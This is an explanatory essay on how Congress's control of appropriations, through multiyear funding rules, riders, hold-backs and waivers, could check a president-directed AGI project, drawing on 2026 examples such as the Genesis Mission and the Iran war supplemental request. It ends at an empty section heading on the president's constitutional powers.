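# Congress's control of funding as a check on a presidentially run AGI project

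## What an executive AGI project is and how federal money reaches it

Under the US Constitution, Congress decides how the federal government raises and spends money, a control known as the power of the purse. Congress can use it to restrain a president without giving him orders, by refusing to pay for something he wants to do or by agreeing to pay only on conditions. Presidents have found ways around this power, and how well it restrains them in a given case tends to depend on details such as which account pays for what, who has to sign, and when the money expires.

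A national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could test Congress's control of funding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. That definition is awkward in a spending law, because an official cannot tell from an invoice for chips whether they will train an AGI or model the weather. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable systems therefore use criteria they can count. A House bill of September 2026, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, generally covers any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

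An executive AGI project is a national effort to build AGI that the president directs, through federal agencies or through companies under their control. The definition includes companies because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, AI development happens mostly in the private sector. A president could bring them in by ordinary contract, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence and control who gets essential materials and services. She suggests that the government could use the second power to monopolize the computing power that large training runs need, which would shut out rivals without formally nationalizing them. She says the feasibility of this is contested, especially if neither Congress nor the courts approve. A company compelled to accept a contract still expects payment, so the government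 would still need money to pay it.

### The published proposals

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. The Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies. It had to address these proposals to Congress because a president cannot grant himself the money or the contracting authority.

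In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argue that the Commission picked the wrong model and should have looked to the Apollo programme. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost about the same share of national income, but the Manhattan Project was classified, military and aimed at a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian and spread its technology widely. They worry that secret, centralized AGI development would concentrate power in a few hands and reduce public trust in the technology. They do not extend the argument to funding, but most members of Congress would find it much easier to follow spending on a project like Apollo than on one like the Manhattan Project.

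In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter called "The Project", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to end up running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers. He did not think the government would need to nationalize the laboratories outright. A project on the Boeing pattern would depend on federal contracts, which Congress funds, unless the companies supplied their own money.

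Hastings-Woodhouse considers the most centralized case, a single project under direct government control. She lists seven features that would make such a project less dangerous, without saying whether it is likely or desirable. The most relevant to Congress is a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or refuse major decisions, such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions. Congress would have to give the board that authority by law. She also wants pause protocols that either the leadership or the technical staff could trigger. Both safeguards depend on people inside the project being willing to use them, whereas Congress controls the project's funding from outside.

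### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no executive AGI project is publicly known. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but the name is little evidence of its ambitions, since Trump has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is a task force that will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

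So far the Super Intelligence Force has acted as a coordinating body. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting took up no new laws or rules. Stan also reports that the Pentagon member will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and similar problems.

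In the latest step, on 3 December, members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed each company would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The Justice Department has a separate task force with a similar name, which guards American AI against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). All of this is supervision, most of it by consent, and does not include building a model.

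The Genesis Mission comes closer to being an executive AGI project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, the Department of Energy runs it, and commentators have likened it to the Manhattan Project. But it falls outside the definition because its declared aim is different. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", and its grants fund work such as fusion modelling, enzyme design and rare-earth extraction. It is still the best current example of how Congress and the executive might handle the money for an AGI project.

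Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden an AGI project. The House bill with the 10²⁵ threshold and a matching Senate bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard reports that both went to committee, and neither has become law. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive, since the November elections produced what Engadget calls "newly-elected Democrat majorities". Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day.

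### What Congress has to pass

Suppose the Energy Department wants to buy a computing cluster for an executive AGI project. The cluster is a building full of AI chips wired together to train one very large model, and it costs $8 billion. (The figures in this example are invented.) The money has to pass through five stages to reach a company: authorization, appropriation, apportionment, obligation and outlay.

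In the textbook order, Congress first passes an authorization, a law that sets up a programme or lets an agency continue one. It often names a sum that Congress may later provide, but it contains no money, so a headline about Congress "authorizing" billions may describe a law that pays for nothing. Under a rule Congress enacted, a law makes an appropriation only if it specifically states that it does. *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff 2020) explains how the Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies that rule. GAO, which is headed by the Comptroller General, audits federal spending for Congress and gives legal opinions on it. It looks for a specific direction to pay and a statement of which funds to use, whether or not the law contains the word "appropriation". A mere authorization fails that test.

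An executive order can't appropriate money. Trump's order could put the Energy Department in charge of the Genesis Mission and give it a list of goals, but any Treasury funds the department spent on those goals had to come from money Congress had appropriated.

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause says that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ..." An appropriation is a law that authorizes an agency to commit the government to payments for a stated purpose, amount and period, and then to draw money from the Treasury to make them. It does not set aside actual cash, as a federal court remarked in 1880.

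Congress's power to spend comes chiefly from the constitutional provision that lets it tax and spend for "the common Defence and general Welfare". The Supreme Court said in 2024 that the Appropriations Clause presupposes this power, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) calls it a common misconception that the Clause is the source. James Madison read the spending provision narrowly, as covering only the subjects that the Constitution goes on to list, and Alexander Hamilton read it broadly. The Court sided with Hamilton in 1936, and it has never struck down a spending law for failing to serve the general welfare. Congress therefore has the power to fund an AGI project.

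Under the Appropriations Clause, only Congress can authorize spending from the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service writes that no power a president holds under the Constitution or a statute lets him spend Treasury money without an appropriation. That is close to settled, though there is some dissent. Stiff describes the two ends of the academic debate. Kate Stith argued in 1988 that every payment of public money needs an appropriation. George Sidak replied a year later that when Congress provides nothing, the president has an implied power to incur claims against the Treasury, to the minimum extent that his constitutional duties require. A president who believed that a rival was months from AGI might find Sidak's view attractive. The Supreme Court has decided relatively few cases on the Clause, but Stiff reads them as going against such a president, because they bar executive officials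 from using their powers to force, directly or indirectly, a payment that Congress has not provided for.

The president sends Congress a budget request before the fiscal year starts on 1 October, but the request has no legal force. The House and Senate appropriations committees question agency officials about their plans and draft the spending bills. Each bill then needs a majority in both chambers, and often more than that in the Senate, as well as the president's signature.

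The Genesis Mission shows how much a president's funding request can differ from what Congress appropriates. For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The two figures cover different sets of offices, so the gap between them only roughly measures the cut. The fiscal year began without a final bill, so a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly earlier levels, funds the department until 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits its impact and that it cannot reach its intended scale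 "without Congress making it their own".

### The limits of purpose, time and amount

Suppose Congress agrees to pay for the cluster and appropriates $10 billion to the Energy Department "for artificial intelligence computing facilities, to remain available until September 30, 2028". That line limits how much money the department can commit, for what purpose and until when, and general statutes reinforce each limit.

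The first is purpose. Under the Purpose Statute, an agency may spend an appropriation only on the objects for which Congress made it. The department can use this money to buy the cluster, but not a fighter aircraft. The Congressional Research Service notes that most appropriations describe a range of expenses and leave the agency to choose among them. It gives the example of a single sum for several grant programmes that doesn't specify how much each should get. Similarly, an appropriation for "artificial intelligence computing facilities" would cover both a machine for climate science and a machine for training an AGI, so if Congress wanted to fund only one of them, it would have to say so.

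The second limit is time. The department has until the end of September 2028 to sign its contract, and on 1 October the unused money stops being available for new ones. The department can also use the money only for needs that belong to that period. An agency cannot use one year's appropriation to pay its staff for work they will do the next year, and likewise the department could not ordinarily use this money to buy electricity that the cluster will need in 2031. The Commission's request for multiyear contracting authority matters because that authority is an exception to this rule. It lets an agency commit itself now to meet needs that would normally wait for a later Congress's money. Congress chooses how long an appropriation is available and may set no time limit. The Constitution imposes one only on appropriations to "raise and support Armies", which may not run for more than two years.

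The limit on amount means the department may not commit the government to more than $10 billion from this appropriation. It could buy one $8 billion cluster, but buying a second at the same price would violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend or promise more than they have. Congress can also leave the amount open by appropriating "such sums as may be necessary". An executive would prefer that wording for a project whose costs nobody can predict, but Congress would give up one of its three limits by accepting it.

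### From the budget office to the payment

Even after the appropriation becomes law, the Energy Department cannot sign anything until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases the money. OMB is part of the president's own executive office and assembles his budget request. Once Congress has acted, OMB parcels out the appropriated money to the agencies by calendar quarter, by project or by some mixture of the two, a process called apportionment. Apportionment arose because some agencies, as Stiff recounts, used to spend everything they had and then ask Congress for more, when it could hardly refuse.

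Apportionment can decide whether the cluster gets built on time. An agency normally needs the full price of a contract in hand when it signs. If OMB released the $10 billion at $1.25 billion a quarter, the department would wait more than a year and a half before it had enough for an $8 billion contract, and with two-year money that would leave it only a few months to sign. If OMB released everything on the first day, the department could sign that week. A president who wanted the project would see to it that OMB did the latter. (One who wanted to starve a programme might be tempted to hold money back, which the Impoundment Control Act restricts.)

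The next step is the obligation, when the government legally commits itself to pay. For the cluster, this happens when the contract is signed. Announcements usually come earlier and use looser language. FedScoop reports that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but a commitment in that sense may be only a plan, and it creates no debt until somebody signs. Awards are closer to obligations. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the department announced $159 million for 12 larger projects in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the mission's first-year total as 297 projects, including those 12 and six smaller ones. The source of such money can also be disputed. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One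 Year In* (2026) reports that Gil has pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

Congress can even let an agency reach this stage without money to pay the contractor. Stiff describes contract authority, which permits an agency to sign contracts but not to pay on them until a later appropriation or another source provides the funds. By then the company has a signed contract and may have started to build, so the later Congress is under considerable pressure when it votes on the funding.

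The last stage is the outlay, when the Treasury pays. For a data center, the payments might stretch over several years as the contractor delivers. They may continue after September 2028, because an agency has five more years to pay bills on contracts it signed by then. GAO can audit the spending at any point and tell Congress whether it thinks the department followed the law.

The gap between obligation and outlay matters a great deal when Congress changes its mind. Suppose new majorities take office after the contract is signed and refuse all further money. The department cannot sign new contracts, but the $8 billion is already obligated to the existing one, so construction can continue for years without another vote. Federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience and settle the contractor's costs, but officials who work for the president decide whether to do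 so unless Congress passes a law requiring it.

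## Why control of funding gives Congress leverage, and how much

In *Federalist* No. 58, James Madison called the power of the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives, by which he meant the House. He pointed to the English House of Commons, which had used its control over the Crown's money to reduce royal power. After 1688, Parliament usually granted money for a year or some other limited period, so the monarch had to keep asking for more. The first Congress also granted money for a limited period in its first appropriations act.

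Zachary Price, a constitutional law scholar, updates the argument in Stanford Law School's *Congress's Power of the Purse and the Trump Administration* (2026). Congress has given the executive branch so much authority that a president can act first in most fields, often without anyone's approval, but his agencies keep needing money. Price therefore considers the power of the purse the only feature of the system that guarantees a continuing political constraint on the executive. His examples are the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis and the war with Iran, both of which Trump began on his own initiative. An executive AGI project could begin the same way, with an order like the one that created the Genesis Mission, and Congress would have a say when the project needed more money.

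The case is stronger because other checks on the president have weakened. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Officials who work for a president lack that immunity, but he can pardon them for federal crimes. The Court also weakened independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that a president can now likely fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. A president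 could probably also fire the members of the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes if they refused to approve a training run. This is uncertain because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and because the board would review the government's own experiments rather than regulate private parties.

Price is less confident that Congress will use its power well. He says the power depends on presidents obeying spending laws and on Congress defending those laws, and he thinks partisanship has made Congress bad at defending them. The National Constitution Center similarly considers the Appropriations Clause probably unenforceable in court and only as effective as Congress's determination to abide by it. It adds that scholars disagree about how far Congress may use funding limits to control a president's discretion, especially in national security. A president who described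 AGI as a weapon would certainly cite that disagreement.

### Who has to win the vote

A president who wants new money for an executive AGI project needs a majority in the House and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Either chamber can refuse the money by doing nothing, so a House majority or 41 senators can block it. The president can't veto that refusal because there is no bill to veto.

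The president's position is much stronger once the project has its money. Congress would then have to pass a law to stop the spending, and he could veto it. An override takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators would be enough to sustain his veto. Congress could also try to remove him. The House can impeach by simple majority, but conviction still takes two thirds of the Senate.

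The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how different the two positions are. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution, already passed by the House, directing Trump to halt military action. KATC's *White House requests $87 billion from Congress for Iran war* described the result as "at least symbolically" curtailing his war powers. Fifty votes is 17 short of what the Senate would need to override a veto. The next day the White House asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, most of it related to the war, according to The Korea Times' *Trump asks Congress for more funds to fight Iran* (2026). Majorities in both chambers had failed to end the war, but Trump still needed their votes to get more money for it. Rosa DeLauro, who is set to chair the House Appropriations Committee in January, told CBS News for *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*: "If they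 want money, they have to get congressional approval."

### How long the money lasts

Congress has the most leverage when it funds the project one year at a time, because the president then has to win a funding vote every year. If a November election replaces a House majority that supports the president, the new majority can refuse to fund the next year's contracts. Parliament used the same arrangement against the Crown.

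Multiyear funding can keep a project running past an election. In spring 2026, Democrats in Congress held up funding for the Department of Homeland Security to win limits on ICE, its immigration enforcement agency. ICE kept operating because, Price explains, its work falls within an emergency exception to the shutdown rules and a tax law had already given it four years of funding. The department's airport security screeners had no such funding and had to work without pay. If lawmakers tried the same tactic against an AGI project with four years of funding, they could shut down the rest of the Energy Department while the project kept buying chips.

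No-year money stays available until the agency spends it. A president with $10 billion of it for a computing cluster could sign the contract in 2027 or in 2032 without asking Congress again. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) notes that activities with multiyear or no-year money may continue during a funding lapse. With either kind of money, opponents who want to stop the project early need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the president's veto.

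Congress has ordinary reasons to fund an AGI project for more than a year at a time. The National Constitution Center says that agencies' operating funds have usually been annual since the First Congress, while large capital projects may get longer funding. A computing cluster is a capital project, and its staff and electricity are operating costs. Congress might therefore provide multiyear funding for the chips and annual funding for the staff and electricity. It would then keep some leverage, but over a much smaller sum, which a president would find easier to replace.

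Continuing resolutions are stopgap funding laws that, according to Mondaq, generally bar agencies from starting new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. A new AGI project would need its own exception. At the end of November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, none of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal year 2027 had become law, so the bar still applied across most of the government. OMB has asked for exceptions in a further stopgap that would run to 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists some of them, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme and permission to begin production of a new battleship.

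Once the project had its first appropriation, a stopgap funding bill would help it, because the money would keep coming while Congress argued. A president might also avoid the stopgap's bar on new projects by presenting the project as part of an existing agency programme, such as the Genesis Mission. Whether that worked would depend on how Congress had described that programme and how closely anyone checked.

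### Must-pass bills and loyal majorities

The argument so far assumes that Congress can vote on the project's funding separately. That funding would more likely be part of a large bill that also paid for soldiers' wages and food inspections, and rejecting the bill would mean a government shutdown.

The December 2026 negotiations show how this weakens the threat. On 1 December, nine Senate Democrats proposed that the next stopgap bar the Pentagon from paying for the use of force against Iran until Congress authorizes it. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats until January, so they need seven Democrats to pass the stopgap (Banner and Backbone, *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11*, 2026). But some of the Democrats who will run key committees next year do not want to use that leverage. DeLauro told reporters that Americans want the war to end but may not believe that "shutting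 the government down ends the war". Gregory Meeks, who is about to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said a shutdown would only close parts of government that Americans rely on. If they hesitate to risk a shutdown over an unpopular war that has raised fuel prices, Congress may hesitate more over a computing cluster that most voters have never heard of.

Must-pass bills can also help Congress, because a president may accept a limit he dislikes to get the rest of the bill. The stopgap that Trump signed in September temporarily stops OMB from putting its proposed changes to the federal grant rules into effect, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). That concession was small and expires with the stopgap on 11 December. The stopgap also extended expiring defence production authorities, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*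 (2026) reports. If a project relied on the Defense Production Act to compel companies to take part, its opponents might be able to let that authority lapse as well as the project's funding.

A majority loyal to the president is a bigger problem for the funding check than the fear of a shutdown. Price observes that members of Congress now tend to support the powers that presidents of their own party claim. Such a majority can also avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold by using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets certain spending and tax bills pass by simple majority. In November, Trump urged Senate Republicans to "immediately move" on a $350 billion reconciliation bill for the military before Democrats take over, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Senate Democrats vow to block funding for Trump’s Iran war*. The bill may well fail. Steptoe's *The Topline* reported before the election that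 most observers considered another reconciliation bill a long shot, and that the Senate majority leader was also sceptical.

But in the last weeks of their majority, fifty senators and the vice president could pass a bill of this kind that gave an AGI project five years of money. The next Congress would need 67 senators to take the money back over a veto, and the incoming Democratic majorities would be far short of that. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a Republican president will limit them even in ordinary spending negotiations.

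### What a project would cost in a year

Congress's leverage also depends on how much the government would have to spend. Nobody has published a budget for an executive AGI project, so the ranges below are rough estimates inferred from other programmes.

| Form of the project | Likely federal cost per year |
|---|---|
| A small classified effort | $5 billion to $15 billion |
| Government purchase of frontier-scale computing | $120 billion to $250 billion |
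| Direction of companies that keep paying | Under $5 billion |

The estimate for a small classified effort starts from a request the White House approved in spring 2026. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, relaying the New York Times, describes a classified $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. The agencies wanted the chips mainly to run existing commercial models on classified networks, and the report gives no yearly figure, but the request is still a useful guide to what a secret computing purchase might cost. A small team with $10 billion a year could build a serious cluster but would have trouble keeping up with the largest companies.

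For the government to buy computing on the largest scale, it would need a budget like those of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. NASA's peak in the Apollo years was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell's shares are closer together, perhaps because Berg and Ho use peak years and count all of NASA's spending.)

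Berg and Ho also estimate the cost from hardware, using projected Nvidia revenue from AI chips and the United States' share of the world's AI computing, and arrive at about $230 billion a year. They calculate that a project controlling all of that hardware could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. They assume ample political support and consolidated private computing, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a smaller project, a secure new data centre of about one gigawatt, compared with 7.4 gigawatts for Berg and Ho's. A one-gigawatt project would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, between the first two rows of the table.

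A president could not easily hide spending of $230 billion a year, which is more than a fifth of the $1.072 trillion in the Senate's defence spending bill for 2027 and nearly 500 times the Senate committee's proposed cap on Genesis-related work. He would have to ask Congress publicly for most of the money.

The government would spend far less if it directed companies that kept paying for the work themselves, because they already spend more than either historical programme did. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reported the four companies' combined plans for capital spending. The total is about three times Berg and Ho's Apollo figure, although not all of it is for AI or will be spent in the United States. The government might pay only for staff, security and some contracts, perhaps a few times the request for the Energy Department's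 AI and quantum office. Companies have already offered to build for the government with their own money. Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* mentions Amazon's $50 billion plan to expand its cloud services for federal customers.

I would expect the companies to keep paying only while they expected a return, however.

### The funding gap

The amount a president must get from Congress in a given year is what remains after he has used everything else:

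**Funding gap = annual cost − money in hand − money that can be moved − outside money**

Money in hand means appropriations still available for the project's purpose and contracts the government has already funded. Money that can be moved comes from other programmes, within legal limits. Outside money comes from companies or other sources that do not need a new appropriation.

The number of votes each side needs depends on the gap between what the project costs and the money available without new appropriations. If the gap is large, either chamber can hold the project back by refusing to fill it. If there is no gap, refusing new money changes nothing that year, and opponents have to pass a law to stop the project, which takes two thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it. Congress therefore has the most leverage over a president who wants the government to buy frontier-scale computing,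 and the least over one who directs companies that keep paying for it themselves. A president who expected a hostile Congress would have a good reason to rely on the companies.

The intelligence agencies' chip purchase falls between the two. According to Cybersecurity Italia, the administration was already reallocating $800 million to get computing power sooner, before Congress had approved the $9 billion. On those figures, about nine tenths of the money still depended on Congress. But the agencies could start without that approval, and it is harder for Congress to refuse funding for a project that is already under way.

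The gap also changes with time. Multiyear funding keeps it small at first, and it grows as that funding runs out. Falling computing prices shrink it. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, so a cluster that costs $100 billion now would cost about $59 billion in two years. If Congress refuses the money for two years, it may delay the project considerably and still face a smaller request at the end. But the request would be smaller only if the president still wanted the same amount of computing, and in a race the president would probably want more.

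### Directives without dedicated money

In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to adopt AI faster without asking Congress for dedicated money to pay for it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that required rapid AI adoption and stronger cyber defence across the government. A national security memorandum followed three days later. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and required agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. On 24 June the White House sent Congress its request for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding, which is outside the annual budget.

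Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found that the request included no dedicated money for the AI software that the two directives required. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. He writes that military commands mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs, and that the war had drained those accounts. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours. Lackey's account of the shortage deserves some caution because he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and, as he discloses, has a commercial interest in the funding he wants.

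AP's *White House seeks $87.6B from Congress for Iran war costs* (2026) gives an independent breakdown that broadly supports his claim. Its main military items are $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operations and $12.1 billion for classified programmes, and it mentions no separate sum for AI. The classified money could include some for AI, so the breakdown can confirm his claim only for the public part of the request.

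Lackey wants Congress to add an explicit budget line for AI software. The software would then not have to compete with fuel and spare parts for money, and Congress would have a specific amount to cut or attach conditions to. If the money stays in a general account, commanders can buy AI without a separate vote, but only with money left over after the war's expenses. By 1 December Congress was still bargaining over the request. Senator Tim Kaine said a deal depended partly on how much of the request Democrats could accept and on how much of the proposed limit on the war Republicans could accept.

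## Conditions that Congress can attach to the money

Congress can fund an executive AGI project and still limit what the project does by attaching a condition to the money. Such a condition, called a rider, either requires an agency to spend money in a certain way or denies it money for a certain use. Stiff notes that Congress may put a rider beside the appropriation, among the general provisions of a spending act, or in a separate law.

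Congress routinely attaches conditions, called riders, to spending bills. *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (Price, 2018) cites a count of about 300 riders a year between 1993 and 2002 that barred agencies from enforcing particular regulations. Riders are appealing largely because a president cannot veto one without also vetoing the funding in the same bill.

### Forms of condition

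Spending laws use six main forms of condition. The wording in the table is invented, for a project that the Energy Department runs.

| Form | Illustrative wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to connect the system to a weapon." | The department may have money from another act |
| Cap | "Not more than $2,000,000,000 may be used for AI training." | Officials can book training costs under another name |
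| Line item | "$8,000,000,000 for one computing cluster; $300,000,000 for its staff and electricity." | The department may have authority to move some of the money |
| Hold-back | "$1,000,000,000 may not be obligated until the Secretary certifies that the cluster is secure against theft." | The Secretary works for the president |
| Staged release | "25 percent is available on enactment, and 25 percent after each of three test reports." | A bad report releases the money as surely as a good one |
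| Expiry date | "To remain available until September 30, 2027." | Contracts signed by then continue |

Negotiators are considering several of these conditions in the current budget talks. The nine Senate Democrats' proposal on the Iran war is a flat ban, and the Senate committee's draft limit on Genesis-related work is a cap.

The value of a hold-back depends on who must certify that its conditions are met. If the energy secretary certifies that the cluster is secure, Congress is relying on someone the president chose and can dismiss. An outside inspector would probably give Congress better information, but the inspector's report will not stop the money unless the law makes the release depend on its findings.

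Congress also cannot make spending depend on the approval of one of its committees. Stiff distinguishes between provisions that require an agency to report its plans and then wait for a set period, and those that require it to report and then get a committee's approval. Approval provisions are constitutionally doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A waiting period gives Congress time to pass a law against the next step, but the president can veto that law. Congress keeps more control if it appropriates only the first instalment and votes on the second after seeing some results, because the president then has to win another vote to continue.

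### Binding text and committee reports

The appropriations committees put many of their most detailed instructions in the reports they publish with each spending bill. An act might provide a lump sum of $10 billion for AI computing, while the committee uses its report to divide the sum among a dozen projects and ask the department not to train an AGI with any of it. The department could lawfully ignore that request, because the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that statements in committee reports about how an agency should spend a lump sum do not bind the agency. Congress can make the instructions binding by repeating them in the act or by requiring in the act that the department follow the report.

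Agencies usually follow the reports anyway, because the same committees write next year's bill. This incentive is weaker for a project that already has several years of money, and weaker still if the president expects to lose the next vote whatever he does. Opponents of an AGI project would therefore want every important limit in the text of the law, including the cap on Genesis-related work if they meant it to hold.

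### A sample rider for an AGI project

Suppose Congress agrees to fund the project but wants an independent check before the largest training runs. A first draft might read:

> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used for a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until the Secretary of Energy has submitted an outside safety audit to the Committees on Appropriations. The President may waive this section if he determines that national security requires it.

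The limit is ten times the threshold in the House bill of September 2026. A determined department could legally get round it, even though it looks strict.

The department could most easily avoid an audit by exploiting the definition of a training run. It could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and start a new run from the finished model, so that each run stayed under the limit even though the total exceeded it. Officials could also call the later stages testing. The limit would become less strict as the field progressed. If researchers learned to get the same ability from a quarter of the computing, a system that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 7.5 × 10²⁵ and would no longer require an audit.

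Administrations have read conditions this way before. From 2011 Congress barred the White House from paying the salary of an "Assistant to the President for Energy and Climate Change". Price writes that President Obama evidently met the literal terms by moving the staff and their work to other positions. Congress also barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent certain states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The department read this as protecting only state officials and kept prosecuting growers and sellers, until a federal appeals court rejected its reading in 2016.

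Another gap is that a rider limited to "this Act" covers only money from one law. The Energy Department may hold unspent money from earlier years, the Pentagon may pay for the run from its own appropriation, or a company may pay for it without federal money. Congress cannot cut off money it does not provide. It met this problem in the 1980s, when Reagan administration officials found ways around the Boland Amendment's ban on funding the Nicaraguan Contras. But Congress does pay the federal officials who would direct the company, so a rider can forbid them to spend working time on the run.

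The audit requirement is also loose. The department could choose a friendly auditor. It could also start training immediately after submitting a damning audit, because the draft requires only that the committees receive an audit.

The waiver could undo all the other conditions, since the president alone decides whether national security requires it. Congress can limit a waiver without removing it, as it did with American troops in Europe around 1990. Price describes a law that barred the use of funds to station more than 261,855 troops permanently in European NATO countries, but let the president go up to 311,855 if he found that national security required it and notified Congress. In September 1991 the Pentagon reported 264,903 active-duty personnel in those countries, which was over the ceiling but well within the waiver's limit. If Greenland and Iceland were not counted as part of Europe,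 the total fell to 261,531 and the president needed no waiver.

A tighter version of the rider would be:

> (a) No officer or employee of the United States may use funds made available by this or any earlier Act, including funds for salaries, to conduct, direct or approve the training of an AI system if training it and every model from which it derives takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. (b) Subsection (a) stops applying to a system 60 days after an auditor with full access to the system and no financial interest in it reports to the Committees on Appropriations that it meets the safety standards in this Act. (c) The President may waive subsection (a) once, for up to 30 days, after notifying both committees in writing. (d) If the executive branch declines to apply any part of this section, no funds are available for the training described in subsection (a).

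Counting all the computing behind a model deals with split training runs, but officials could still argue about what "derives" means, such as whether it covers a model trained on text that an older model wrote. Congress would need to lower the threshold as methods improved, and it would have to write the safety standards, which is much harder than writing the rider. The project's opponents would also have to get the rider renewed every year, because a condition in an annual spending act normally lapses with that year's money unless Congress clearly makes it permanent.

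According to Stiff, when the Justice Department decides that a rider is unconstitutional, it usually asks whether Congress would have wanted the appropriation without the rider. If it thinks so, it may tell the agency to spend the money and ignore the condition. Subsection (d) would answer the question in advance by making clear that Congress would rather provide nothing. Government lawyers might try to disregard the subsection too, but they would then be claiming a right to spend money that Congress had refused, which is much harder to defend.

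### The president's constitutional powers

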